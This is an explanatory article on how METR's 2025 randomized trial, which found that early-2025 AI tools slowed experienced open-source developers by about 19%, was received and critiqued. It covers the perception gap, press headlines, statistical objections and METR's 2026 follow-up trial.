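# Reception and critiques of METR's 2025 finding that AI slowed experienced developers

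## The 2025 trial and how the public read it

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced AI systems can do. In July 2025 it published a randomized trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on their own projects, some with AI tools available and some without. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. Both figures apply to the tools in use from February to June 2025. People disagreed about what the results meant from the day they were published.

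Beth Barnes, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, founded METR, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in a blog post about the paper. The group usually tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as it did with GPT-5 before OpenAI released it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). It timed programmers because AI progress could accelerate if AI tools speed up the people who build AI, and METR wants early warning of that. Gary Marcus (2025), in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, quoted an email in which METR said it wanted to know how close AI was to automating the job of a research engineer at an AI lab. METR added that people often suggest simply asking lab employees how much faster AI makes them. The trial provided evidence about the reliability of such estimates as well as about the tools.

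### How the trial worked

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, for a repository (the shared store of a project's code and its history) to which they regularly contributed. METR asked for tasks of two hours at most, so developers broke up larger ones. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip assigned the task to one of two conditions.

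In the AI-allowed condition, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none if they didn't expect it to help. In the AI-disallowed condition, they could use search engines but no generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model. They usually recorded their screens as they worked, and they submitted the work as a pull request, a proposed code change that another developer typically reviews. They then reported how long they had spent on it before and after the review.

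One example in the paper comes from stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function for splitting text into sentences treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes.

The main strength of this design is that METR's developers committed to each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests. AI can raise all of these without anyone getting more done, because the code gets wordier or one job is split into several.

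The developers typically had more than a decade of experience, and on average they had spent five years on the repository they worked on in the study and made 1,500 commits to it. The repositories averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. METR found the developers through its professional networks and by approaching active contributors to popular projects, and paid them $150 an hour. One participant, Domenic Denicola, has described taking part. He is the sole active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. He worked through 19 tasks on weekends between mid-March and late April 2025, nine with AI and ten without, recording 31.25 hours in total.

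On tasks where AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR supplied the subscription and a short live training session. About 93% of the developers had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. The tools were also new. Denicola recalled that Cursor had made its agent mode (in which the AI searches and edits files by itself) the default only in February 2025, and that OpenAI's Codex agent had not come out when he took part.

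### The slowdown and the perception gap

METR defined the effect as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A positive value is a slowdown and a negative one a speedup. The raw averages give +34%, but by chance the coin had put slightly harder tasks, judged by the developers' own forecasts, into the AI-allowed group. METR corrected for this with a regression on the logarithm of task time. In outline:

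log(time) = a + b × log(forecast) + c × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + noise

The effect is then e^c − 1. The logarithm suits the data because a few tasks take many times longer than the typical one. Denicola, who took part in the trial and later went through its method, thought the model was reasonable. It lowers the estimate to +19%. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no slowdown to one about twice the headline figure.

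Everyone METR asked had expected AI to speed developers up. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | A 60-minute task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
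| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

METR's own staff didn't predict the slowdown either. Nate Rush, one of the two lead authors, told Reuters he had written down beforehand that he expected "a 2x speed up, somewhat obviously" (*AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds*).

The difference between the last two rows is the perception gap. It is odd because these developers were otherwise decent judges of their own work. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for the others. But they got the direction of AI's effect wrong, and weeks of using the tools barely changed their opinion.

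Nobody has fully explained this gap, and Rush, in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, called its cause a question for future work. There are some plausible guesses. Sean Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, thought that working with AI takes less mental effort, so time seems to pass faster, and that people get side jobs done while they wait for the model. As circumstantial evidence, he noted that 69% of the developers kept using the AI tools after the study and that screen recordings of AI-allowed tasks had more stretches with no activity. Denicola's experience fits, since he made a game of getting the agent to do a repetitive job with as little help as possible and found this more fun than typing out similar code, though he didn't think it was faster. Another participant, Ruben Bloom, blamed Facebook and X. In remarks collected in Michael Tsai's *Study on AI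 Coding Tools* (2025), Bloom said he had often looked at something else while a prompt ran and stayed there long after it had finished, though he was more careful about this during the study.

### How METR chose its headline

In August 2025, METR published an account of how it decided which of these findings to put first. It expected the chart comparing the forecasts with the measured result to be shared without the paper, so that many people would read only the chart's title. It considered two candidates, one centered on the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and another that started from "AI Slows Down Developers".

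METR considered the perception gap more robust than the slowdown. The interval for the slowdown comes close to zero, but all of it is far from what developers and experts believed. Even if the true effect were only +2%, the developers' later estimate of −20% would be off by 22 percentage points. METR also thought the gap was more likely to recur in other settings, and suspected that the slowdown might not hold for different ways of working or for future models.

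METR put the slowdown first anyway. Its staff trusted the measurement for the setting they had studied, and thought "overestimate" understated a real effect. They were also wary of their own views. Many people at METR believe AI is already impressive and improving quickly, and if they were wrong, playing down a result that suggested otherwise would mislead the public. The slowdown also seemed at odds with METR's earlier research on the growing length of tasks AI agents can complete, and METR saw this as another reason to state it openly.

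The compromise was to add context to the title and subtitle: the developers' experience, the size and complexity of the projects, the number of people and tasks. METR had learned this from the reception of its research on task length, which many people had taken as a claim about all tasks when it covered only software tasks that a computer can grade. The paper also has a list of conclusions that its evidence does not support:

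- that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers;
- that AI fails to speed up people in other fields;
- that AI systems of the near future will not speed up developers in this same setting;
- that no better way of using the existing tools would produce a speedup there;
- that developers with much more AI experience would see no speedup;
- that these 16 developers got no speedup on any task.

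METR's choice of headline is debatable, because it led with the finding it was less confident would generalize and relied on qualifiers to stop people from generalizing it. Whether that worked depended on how editors handled the qualifiers.

### The coverage of July 2025

None of the outlets that covered the trial most prominently put "early-2025" or anything similar in a headline. Some headlines did keep the word "experienced". Reuters used it and softened the claim further with "some". Fortune used it too, at least in the version it republished six months later, Sasha Rogelberg's *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (2026), whose headline also limits the result to "one experiment". TechCrunch left the word out but claimed only that AI coding tools "may not speed up every developer". Ars Technica specified open-source developers and said they were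 19 percent slower, without mentioning their experience.

Other headlines were about developers or coding in general. A post on Bucknell University's website, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, reused The Register's headline, which has neither qualifier. Billy Perrigo's *AI Promised Faster Coding. This Study Disagrees* (2025) in TIME and Axios' *AI's elusive coding speedup* (2025) also had neither. The trade press was often blunter. In *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?*, ITPro wrote that the tools are "actually slowing developers down". LeadDev instead led with the perception gap in *AI doesn't make devs as productive as they think, study finds* (2025), which is roughly the headline that METR had considered and rejected.

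People who read past the headline usually found the caveats. Reuters reported that the authors did not expect the slowdown to carry over to junior engineers or to people working in unfamiliar code. Perrigo passed on their warning against generalizing, and added that in METR's other research the length of software tasks AI can do was doubling every seven months. Axios called the study rigorous but small, and said the findings could soon be obsolete. So the complaint that journalists hid the trial's limits is mostly unfair to the articles, though it has some merit when applied to the headlines.

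Rogelberg made two errors that make the developers look less experienced than they were. She gave them an average of five years of experience, but that was how long they had worked on their particular repositories, and most had been programming for at least twice that long. She also wrote that the AI tools were brand new to them, but a little over half were new to Cursor and hardly any were new to language models. The second error matters because much of the later argument is about how well the developers knew their tools.

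### Four readings

Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, summed up the social media reaction on the day after publication as Twitter users saying the result was clearly wrong and Bluesky users saying "See, I told you so." The more considered responses divided less neatly, into about four positions.

Some readers concluded that people overstate how useful AI is. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, had always named coding assistance when asked what generative AI was good for, so the trial shocked him. If the finding is general and replicable, he wrote, it is "a serious blow to generative AI's flagship use case". He put the "if" in capitals and quoted METR's caveats at length. The writer of the Bucknell University post wanted the paper in the news feeds of AI company CEOs who hope to shrink their workforces. Economists took a broader version of the same view.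 Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, whom Rogelberg interviewed, had found a productivity gain of only about 3% among users of AI tools in a study of 25,000 Danish workers, and he took METR's result as a reminder to be cautious about when to use them. *The effect of AI tools on coding*, on the blog Language Log, drew the narrower and more defensible lesson that users' opinions about their own productivity are not always accurate.

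Willison thought the developers had not yet learned the tools, and that the learning curve for AI-assisted programming is much steeper than most people expect. He noted that 56% of them had never used Cursor, and that a quarter of the group got faster with AI, including the developer with the most Cursor experience. Rush replied that no single factor was likely to explain the result. Willison agreed, but admitted that he was still tempted to pick one. Quentin Anthony, a participant whose tasks took 38% less time with AI, also blamed the way people use the tools, but not a lack of skill. He explained in The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) that a model often seems so close to a solution that developers keep prompting it long after they should have stopped. He strictly limits the time he spends with a model.

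More skeptical readers thought the trial could not settle whether AI had slowed the developers down or sped them up. Recht wrote of a study "purportedly showing" a slowdown, and mocked a chart in which four of the five bars are predictions. Third Bit's *No Satisfaction* (2025) credited Cat Hicks, a psychological scientist who studies software developers, and others with explaining the flaws in METR's method, and wished for a workshop that would teach programmers to run trustworthy experiments on AI. Tsai also distrusted the design, and suspected that the benefit of AI varies hugely between developers. These doubts have some basis in the numbers, since the trial had only 16 participants and its confidence interval starts just two percentage points above zero, so a slightly wider interval would include a small speedup.

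METR considered the trial a valid snapshot, showing a real slowdown in one setting with the tools of one half-year. Its progress report cites two favorable reviews, one by Goedecke, a staff engineer at GitHub, and one by a co-founder of Google Docs. Goedecke, who often complains about AI studies, called this the best one on AI in engineering that he had seen. He liked that METR had tested current tools on real tasks in very large codebases, with professionals who knew their code. His explanation for the slowdown was that almost all of the public repositories in the trial were libraries or compilers, which he calls "pure" software, where the bar for acceptable code is far higher than for a startup's prototype dashboard.

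In *Not So Fast*, Google Docs co-founder Steve Newman (2025) first suspected that the result was "too bad to be true" and looked for ways it could be spurious. For example, developers might have worked harder on AI-disallowed tasks to beat the machine, but that effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and no such decline appeared. He ended up believing the finding. He also believed some of the stories of huge gains, since those tend to come from small new projects and METR had studied large old ones. His review is probably the clearest account of the method for a general reader, but he was not an outsider. The paper's authors thank him for close review and feedback, and he thanks them for early access and for commenting on his draft.

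Denicola, who took part in the trial, reached a similar view after some doubt. One of his AI-allowed tasks had taken 4 hours and 7 minutes against a forecast of 30 minutes, and another 4 hours and 20 minutes against a forecast of one hour, so he wondered whether METR had just been unlucky in how tasks were randomly assigned. But he had both overestimated and underestimated tasks, with and without AI, and he decided to trust the average over 246 tasks more than his hunches about a few. He expected better tools to change the picture, especially once a developer could run several agents in parallel. On this reading, the 19% figure was bound to go out of date. METR began a follow-up trial with newer tools in August 2025, within weeks of publishing the first.

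## Objections to the measurement: few developers, new to the tools

Critics gave two main reasons to think METR had measured badly in the first trial: the developers were new to the tools, and there were only 16 of them. If the measurement was flawed, a follow-up with newer tools could not correct it.

### Whether the developers were still learning

Willison thought that METR had timed people on a steep learning curve. Gergely Orosz took up the idea in *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, an article in his newsletter for software engineers. He pointed out that Quentin Anthony, the only participant then known to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours, got much faster with AI. Orosz admitted that one developer is a poor sample. But he had also gathered views from about 200 engineers, and those who had used AI tools for less than six months were more likely to think badly of them.

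Anthony's account suggests that practice might teach developers which tasks to give a model. He has models write tests and explain unfamiliar code, but he writes low-level code for graphics chips himself, because models have seen little of it and do it badly. Orosz also described a difficulty that more practice might not fix. He does his best work when he is absorbed in one problem, and waiting for a model forces him to switch to something else.

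Sources disagree on how many of the 16 developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues reported that seven (44%) had, so Willison was right that 56% had never used it. Orosz reversed the figures and wrote that 44% had never used it.

The figures for Anthony's speedup differ. Orosz gives 38%, but Becker and colleagues estimated a change in completion time of roughly −25% for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, a group that at first included only Anthony. Part of the difference may be that Orosz describes the 38% as an increase in speed, and someone who works 1.38 times as fast needs about 28% less time. The −25% is the better comparison for the +19% because both come from the same kind of regression.

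Even that figure no longer holds for experienced users. After METR published the paper, a second developer got in touch with a correction, saying they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, so the estimate for the two together is about zero. Becker and colleagues explain this in a footnote but did not change their chart, which still shows a speedup. *Reading the METR Productivity Study*, a blog post that sets out the correction, concludes that there is too little data to tell what happens after 50 hours. The post still considers a learning curve plausible, and compares the developers to a carpenter on the first morning with a miter saw.

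Rush replied to Willison that some earlier experiments had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools than METR's participants had, so inexperience doesn't explain why METR's result was different. More than 90% of METR's participants had prompted language models before, and prompting was the only skill that most outside reviewers had worried about until they heard the result. The expert forecasters also predicted large speedups, even though METR had told them how experienced the developers were. According to someone who advised METR on the paper's statistics, the forecasters were told that only a quarter of the developers had used Cursor.

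Rush argued that developers who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it, so a trial of such people could show a speedup only because their unaided work had slowed. He conceded that METR's trial provided little evidence about skills that take hundreds of hours to learn. His comparison with earlier experiments is also weaker than it looks, since several of them used small, self-contained exercises. AI might help beginners with those exercises but require long practice to be useful on harder work.

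Becker and colleagues found no clear signs of learning within the trial. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as it slowed the others. The slowdown did not shrink noticeably over the first 50 hours of Cursor use, and it was similar with each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks excluded. If developers improved quickly at the start, these comparisons should have shown some of that improvement.

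These comparisons rest on little data, though. Each developer did eight or nine AI-allowed tasks on average, at around two hours each, so someone new to Cursor finished with roughly 20 hours of practice. Evidence about the 40th hour comes mostly from developers who had used Cursor before the study. Excluding each developer's first eight tasks leaves only 29 of the 136 AI-allowed tasks, from nine developers. The comparisons are decent evidence against a large, quick gain from learning the basics, but they provide little evidence about slower gains.

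### Two participants on their own experience

Denicola is the kind of participant Willison had in mind. His employer, Google, bars him from using most outside AI tools at work, so before the trial he had used AI for coding only on weekend projects, mainly through autocomplete and chatbots, and had little experience with agents. Yet he doubts his inexperience explains much of the slowdown. He found agent mode easy to learn, and thought METR's short training and some reading had been enough.

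He blamed the quality of the agent's work. It ignored conventions visible in neighboring test files and got stuck in loops over formatting errors. When he was adding support for a newer feature of CSS, the language that styles web pages, Google's Gemini model kept including a constant that isn't in the standard. Sometimes he refined a prompt until it produced three or four good tests in a row, but then the session went wrong and he had to restart it.

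One detail of his account does support the learning-curve argument. He had not written standing instructions for the agent, because a few weekends of work didn't justify the effort, but he thought they might be worthwhile if he could use agents in his day job. Ruben Bloom, who works on a discussion forum's code, had also put off writing such instructions, which he attributed to laziness, and he kept having to fix the same small breaches of his project's conventions. Some of experienced users' advantage may therefore come from preparation rather than skill, and developers have little reason to prepare for a trial that gives each of them about 20 hours with AI.

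The trial may also have changed how people used AI. Several developers told METR that taking part had sometimes led them to use it where it was unproductive. Developers who said they had been experimenting, or using AI as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it normally. Becker and colleagues do not consider the difference clear, and with so few people in each group it could easily be due to chance.

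### How +34% became +19%

The statistical objections are aimed at the regression behind the headline figure. In the paper's notation, it is:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time spent on a task, including any changes after review. AI marks whether the coin flip allowed AI use, and F is the forecast time for the task without AI. The coefficient δ captures how closely actual times follow the forecasts. If δ is 1, a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long. The constant α accounts for any general tendency to forecast too high or too low, and the noise term ε covers everything else that makes task times differ.

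For tasks with the same forecast, e^β is the ratio of the average time with AI allowed to the average time without it. This holds only if the noise behaves the same way in both conditions, so that it cancels out of the ratio.

The estimate of β is about 0.174, and e^0.174 is 1.19, which gives the +19%. Its standard error is about 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for β is 0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.08, or roughly 0.02 to 0.33, which converts to +2% to +39%.

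Developers forecast that the AI-allowed tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed ones, so the AI-allowed tasks happened to be harder. A gap that size can easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it inflates the raw figure of +34%. Dividing 1.34 by 1.09, the ratio of the two forecasts, gives 1.23, so unequal difficulty explains most of the drop from +34% to +19%. The rest probably comes from the logarithm, which reduces the influence of very long tasks.

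Two of Denicola's tasks show why that matters. The performance problem took him 247 minutes with AI instead of 30. If F was 30 minutes and forecasts are right on average, the average effect of AI raises the time to about 36 minutes, and ε accounts for the remaining factor of seven. One of his bug fixes without AI took 6 minutes instead of 20. In a plain average, the performance problem counts as much as 41 of these bug fixes.

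The width of METR's interval implies that actual times typically missed the regression's prediction by a factor of almost two, in either direction. With that much noise, 19 tasks like Denicola's would give an interval from about 43% less time to 74% more if the estimated effect were zero. METR gave Bloom the interval for his own tasks, which ran from 40% less time to 200% more. One participant's results, including Anthony's speedup, therefore can't confirm or refute the slowdown.

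### Recht's objection

Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted the coin flips but objected to what happened after them. He reasoned that each task has two possible times, one with AI and one without, and that METR could observe only one of them. That alone is not a problem. If you lay playing cards face down and turn over a random half, the share of red cards among them is a good guide to the share among the rest, but only because turning over one card doesn't change the color of another.

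Recht argued that METR's trial violates the stable unit treatment value assumption, which holds that the outcome for each unit depends only on how that unit was assigned. The trial had no separate control group, because the same 16 developers worked in both conditions. They also chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. A developer may be faster with a new tool by the eighth use, or sluggish by the fourth task in a row, so the time a task takes may depend on what the developer did before it as well as on the task's random assignment.

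The regression puts all of this in ε, which it assumes is unrelated to the AI condition and independent from one task to the next. It also assumes that AI has the same proportional effect on everyone. Recht concluded that the design can't produce a precise estimate of the speedup, and that the error bars were made up. He would have been content with the averages and standard deviations of the two groups, though the plain averages make AI look worse, at +34%.

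Recht has a good case on the error bars but a weaker one on the slowdown itself. If developers ordered their tasks without regard to whether AI was allowed, tiredness would affect both kinds of task about equally, adding noise without favoring either. Tiredness could create a false slowdown only if the order depended on whether AI was allowed, for example if developers did the AI-disallowed tasks while they were fresh and left the AI-allowed ones for the evening. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility. No developer reported doing it, but METR can't rule it out because it could not see their whole working days.

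The psychologist Cat Hicks suspected that working with AI changes how a developer approaches the next task, which could contaminate the comparison. This is possible, though the next task was about as likely to allow AI as to forbid it. The assumption that AI affects everyone equally is false, since about a quarter of the developers got faster. The estimated effect, β, is therefore best read as an average and is a poor guide to the effect on any one developer.

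### What the checks can and cannot settle

Becker and colleagues recalculated the effect in many ways to see whether it depended on their choices. These are some of the results:

| Change to the analysis | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
| Leave out 25 early tasks that METR randomized by another method | +20% |
| Keep only developers who finished all their assigned tasks | +21% |
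| Keep only developers who finished all their AI-disallowed tasks | +42% |
| Keep only developers who used similar code editors in both conditions | +24% |
| Use the length of screen recordings instead of reported times | +25% |
| Make extreme assumptions about missing review times, in either direction | +14% and +23% |

The recordings cover only some of the tasks. For those same tasks, the estimate from the developers' own reports is +24%, so the developers do not seem to have misreported their hours in a way that matters. The +42% estimate shows how much the result can change when a few people drop out of the sample. All seven estimates are positive, so it is unlikely that METR found a slowdown because of one arbitrary choice. But they all use the same 246 tasks, which makes them much weaker evidence than seven separate trials would be.

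Developers used no AI in 16% of the AI-allowed recordings that METR labeled, and they used it against the rules in three of the 54 AI-disallowed ones. Both behaviors made the conditions more alike, so they are more likely to have hidden part of an effect than to have created one.

Some readers were suspicious of the pay because $150 an hour rewards slow work. But the same incentive applied whether or not developers could use AI, and METR feared that a bonus for each finished task would tempt them to split up their tasks or lower their standards. Bloom, whose fee went to his employer, said he had too much to do to work slowly on purpose.

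After first publishing the paper, Becker and colleagues added a section comparing several ways of estimating the uncertainty. One method allows for the possibility that errors are correlated across tasks by the same developer, which addresses part of Recht's complaint, and it gives a similar interval. Another repeatedly resamples the developers and then each developer's tasks. It gives a somewhat wider interval, which matters because the original one starts so close to zero.

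METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task, but it did not pick its developers at random from a larger population. The simpler interval is defensible for a claim about these 16 people, but an analysis meant to cover similar developers also has to allow for chance in who took part.

Recht had asked METR to publish a simple table of developers, conditions and times so that others could run their own checks. METR released its data and code that summer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) cites an economist's statistical replication in the newsletter *Inexact Science* as a sign that the paper was well received. A replication from the same data can expose calculation errors but can't remove any bias from the order in which developers did their tasks.

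Hicks also questioned the perception gap. The developers made their forecasts task by task, but afterward they gave a single estimate of AI's effect on all their work. That estimate relied on memory and may have given too much weight to the last few tasks. The instructions may also have led them to expect a speedup, because METR called the project a "Human Uplift Pilot" and told developers they might find it useful to know if AI "actually speeds you up".

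These criticisms are fair, and they make the −20% a rough figure, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. The forecasts for individual tasks added up to nearly the same number, −24%, and the outside experts, who had no work of their own to recall, were even more optimistic.

### What a repeat of the trial might find

An independent 2026 reanalysis treats METR's trial as one of many that researchers might have run, each with its own developers, tasks and ways of using AI. In its model, a trial's result has three parts: the average effect across all such trials, a deviation particular to that trial, and the error from measuring a limited number of tasks. METR's confidence interval covers only the error from measuring a limited number of tasks.

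A single trial can't show how much results vary between trials. The reanalysis therefore based its assumptions about that variation on 276 sets of medical trials and six sets of economic ones, and also tried a deliberately vague assumption. Depending on the choice, the probability that AI slows developers down on average across trials was between 66% and 79%. If coding trials vary as much as the economic ones, the 95% interval for that average effect is −55% to +193%. The interval for the result of a single new trial is wider, at about −71% to +351%, which for a task that takes an hour without AI means between 17 minutes and four and a half hours.

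The reanalysis hardly changes the estimate for METR's own sample. Under every assumption used in the reanalysis, that estimate stayed within a percentage point or two of +19%, and its interval stayed above zero. Readers can be fairly confident that AI slowed these developers on these tasks and still have little idea what the next trial would show.

The exact ranges are less trustworthy than the general point. Their width depends almost entirely on variation borrowed from trials in economics, and nobody knows whether trials of AI coding tools differ from each other as much. The reanalysis suggests they may differ more, because AI only assists with some tasks but can take over others completely. If so, even these ranges are too narrow.

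## Whether the result applies to other work and later tools

Even if METR accurately measured the slowdown among 16 developers working on their own projects, the result may not apply to anyone else. A common objection is that METR chose a setting where AI was bound to do badly: maintainers who knew their code intimately, large old codebases, strict reviewers, and short tasks that the developers picked themselves. Heavy AI users may also have chosen not to take part. The tools soon changed, so it was unclear whether newer ones still slowed developers down.

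### An unfavorable setting

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Three concern the setting: how well the developers knew their repositories, how large and complex the code was, and how much of their knowledge of it was undocumented. The other two are the AI's unreliable output and the developers' optimism, which may have led them to keep using a tool that was slowing them down.

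Of the reasons the slowdown might not apply to other work, the developers' familiarity with their tasks has the best evidence. In the second half of the study, before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, developers rated how often they had done that kind of work and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, thinking of a specialized part of the code that one person maintains, saw "no way agent mode can do better than me".

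There is less evidence about large codebases. It consists of developers' remarks, such as a complaint that the AI introduced as many errors as it fixed in a big restructuring, and a comparison with earlier experiments on small new programs. In one of those experiments, developers wrote a basic JavaScript web server 56% faster with AI. But that experiment also used an older model and different people, so the difference can't all be attributed to the size of the codebase.

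Strict standards increase the time developers spend checking and fixing unreliable output, though they were not one of the 21 factors. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

Becker and colleagues could not tell whether the choice of tasks affected the result. The two-hour limit kept the work to tasks "from the small end", as one developer put it, and the trial left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Small, well-defined tasks should suit AI, but experts also do them quickly. Bloom held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new work, which was hard to write up as a task and which he thought AI might have helped with more.

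The effect of recruitment is just as unclear. During recruitment, no one told METR that they were unwilling to give up AI, but one developer said after the study that they would probably not take part again because they did not want to work without it.

Becker and colleagues wrote that their results are consistent with substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. METR didn't study that kind of work, so the results aren't evidence of such speedups. In *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues conjecture that gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code. They found no study designed to test this.

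### The case for generalizing

Some readers thought METR was too modest about how widely its result applies. In an online discussion that several study participants and a METR author joined, one reader argued that the result generalizes well. The reader claimed that AI is more likely to slow programmers down than speed them up, unless they are very incompetent and doing routine work that needs little context, and that they usually won't notice the slowdown. Another reader added that language models are optimized to seem useful, which would explain why people misjudge them in many settings.

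A related argument is that experienced developers are the right people to study even if AI helps beginners, because beginners contribute little to the economy or to AI research and either quit or become experienced.

These arguments give more reason to generalize the perception gap than the slowdown. Of the factors that might explain the slowdown, Becker and colleagues had the best evidence for developers' familiarity with the code. But experienced developers also change jobs, start new projects and fix libraries they have never seen, so they don't always work on code they have known for five years.

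Bloom accepted that AI might have slowed him down in early 2025, but because the models had improved so much since February, he thought it would be a mistake to still be citing the finding three months later. He hoped METR would have published a follow-up by then, but it took seven months.

### The follow-up trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on a trial that METR started in August 2025. In it, 57 developers, ten from the earlier trial and 47 new ones, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Their median experience was ten years. METR kept the coin flip for each task but paid $50 an hour instead of $150. It also recruited from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025.

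| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | A 60-minute task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither rules out a small slowdown. The change between the trials is somewhat clearer. Assuming the estimates for the 2025 group and the returning developers are independent, the ratio of AI-allowed to AI-disallowed time fell by about 31%, with a rough interval of 5% to 50%. The comparison is imperfect because only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they may differ from the six who didn't.

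The result for the new developers does not fit well with the explanation that mature codebases were the main cause of the 2025 slowdown. If that were so, AI should have helped these developers more, because their projects included smaller and newer ones, but their estimated speedup was smaller. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance, and the two groups differ in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the conjecture about new code as settled.

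### Why METR distrusts its numbers

METR considers the follow-up an unreliable guide to how AI was affecting developers. Its main worry is the selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial was missing many of those who expected the most from AI.

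Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

This could hide a speedup. Suppose AI cuts the time a developer spends on routine fixes by 10% and on building test tools by 90%. If the developer submits only routine fixes, even a perfectly run trial will show a 10% reduction.

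The pay cut to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse, since developers were compensated less for working without a favorite tool. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so it can't separate their effects cleanly.

The time records also became harder to trust. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and some told METR they had trouble saying how long the original task had taken. AI looks slow if all the waiting time is counted and fast if only active attention is. Developers in the 2025 trial could also work on several tasks at once, but agents made this much more common.

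METR judged several other problems less severe. Some developers chose different kinds of work when they had agents, or produced code of different quality with AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the hardest of those tasks, the remaining tasks done without AI are easier, which makes AI look worse by comparison.

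### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR concluded that its estimates probably understate the true speedup. It also noted that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. METR believed, partly from talking to developers, that AI helped them more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

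METR's inference depends on developers holding back the tasks where AI would have helped most. It isn't obvious that they did, because in 2025 they were wrong even about the direction of AI's average effect. But the inference only requires their forecasts to rank the tasks roughly correctly, so that AI tends to save more time on tasks where they predicted it would.

An independent analyst checked this with METR's data in March 2026. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. The analyst also estimated an effect for each developer, using a model that pulls noisy individual results toward the average. The largest estimated reduction for any developer was 25%.

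This weakly supports METR's view of the direction of the bias. The analyst tried several cutoffs, chose one that gave a larger difference, and did not calculate how uncertain the estimates were, so the gap between −12% and −5% could be partly or entirely noise.

The analyst then roughly estimated the effect of the missing data, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were absent and that they resembled the most favorable cases in the sample. The analyst chose these assumptions to favor a large speedup, but the estimate was still only about −20%. The true speedup could be larger, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. For example, the submitted tasks can't be used to calculate how often AI shortens a job from 20 hours to two.

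METR's inference about the likely direction of the bias is reasonable, but −4% and −18% are not guaranteed minimum speedups. Chance could have exaggerated either speedup, and the unreliable time records could have biased the estimates in either direction.

METR has proposed several changes to the design. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a while, and assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding some. Randomizing by developer, so that each person always or never uses AI, would also make developers less selective about the tasks they submit. But it would put off even more AI enthusiasts, and METR would need more people to detect the same effect.

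### Two ways to misread the update

The −18% estimate doesn't prove that AI sped up the developers' work. It comes from ten returning developers, its interval includes a 9% slowdown, and the estimate for the larger group of new developers was much smaller. METR doesn't trust either number as a measure of AI's effect.

The opposite mistake comes from METR's wording. METR's post described the result as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign meant less time. A reader could easily take a negative speedup to mean that AI had slowed the developers down by 18%.

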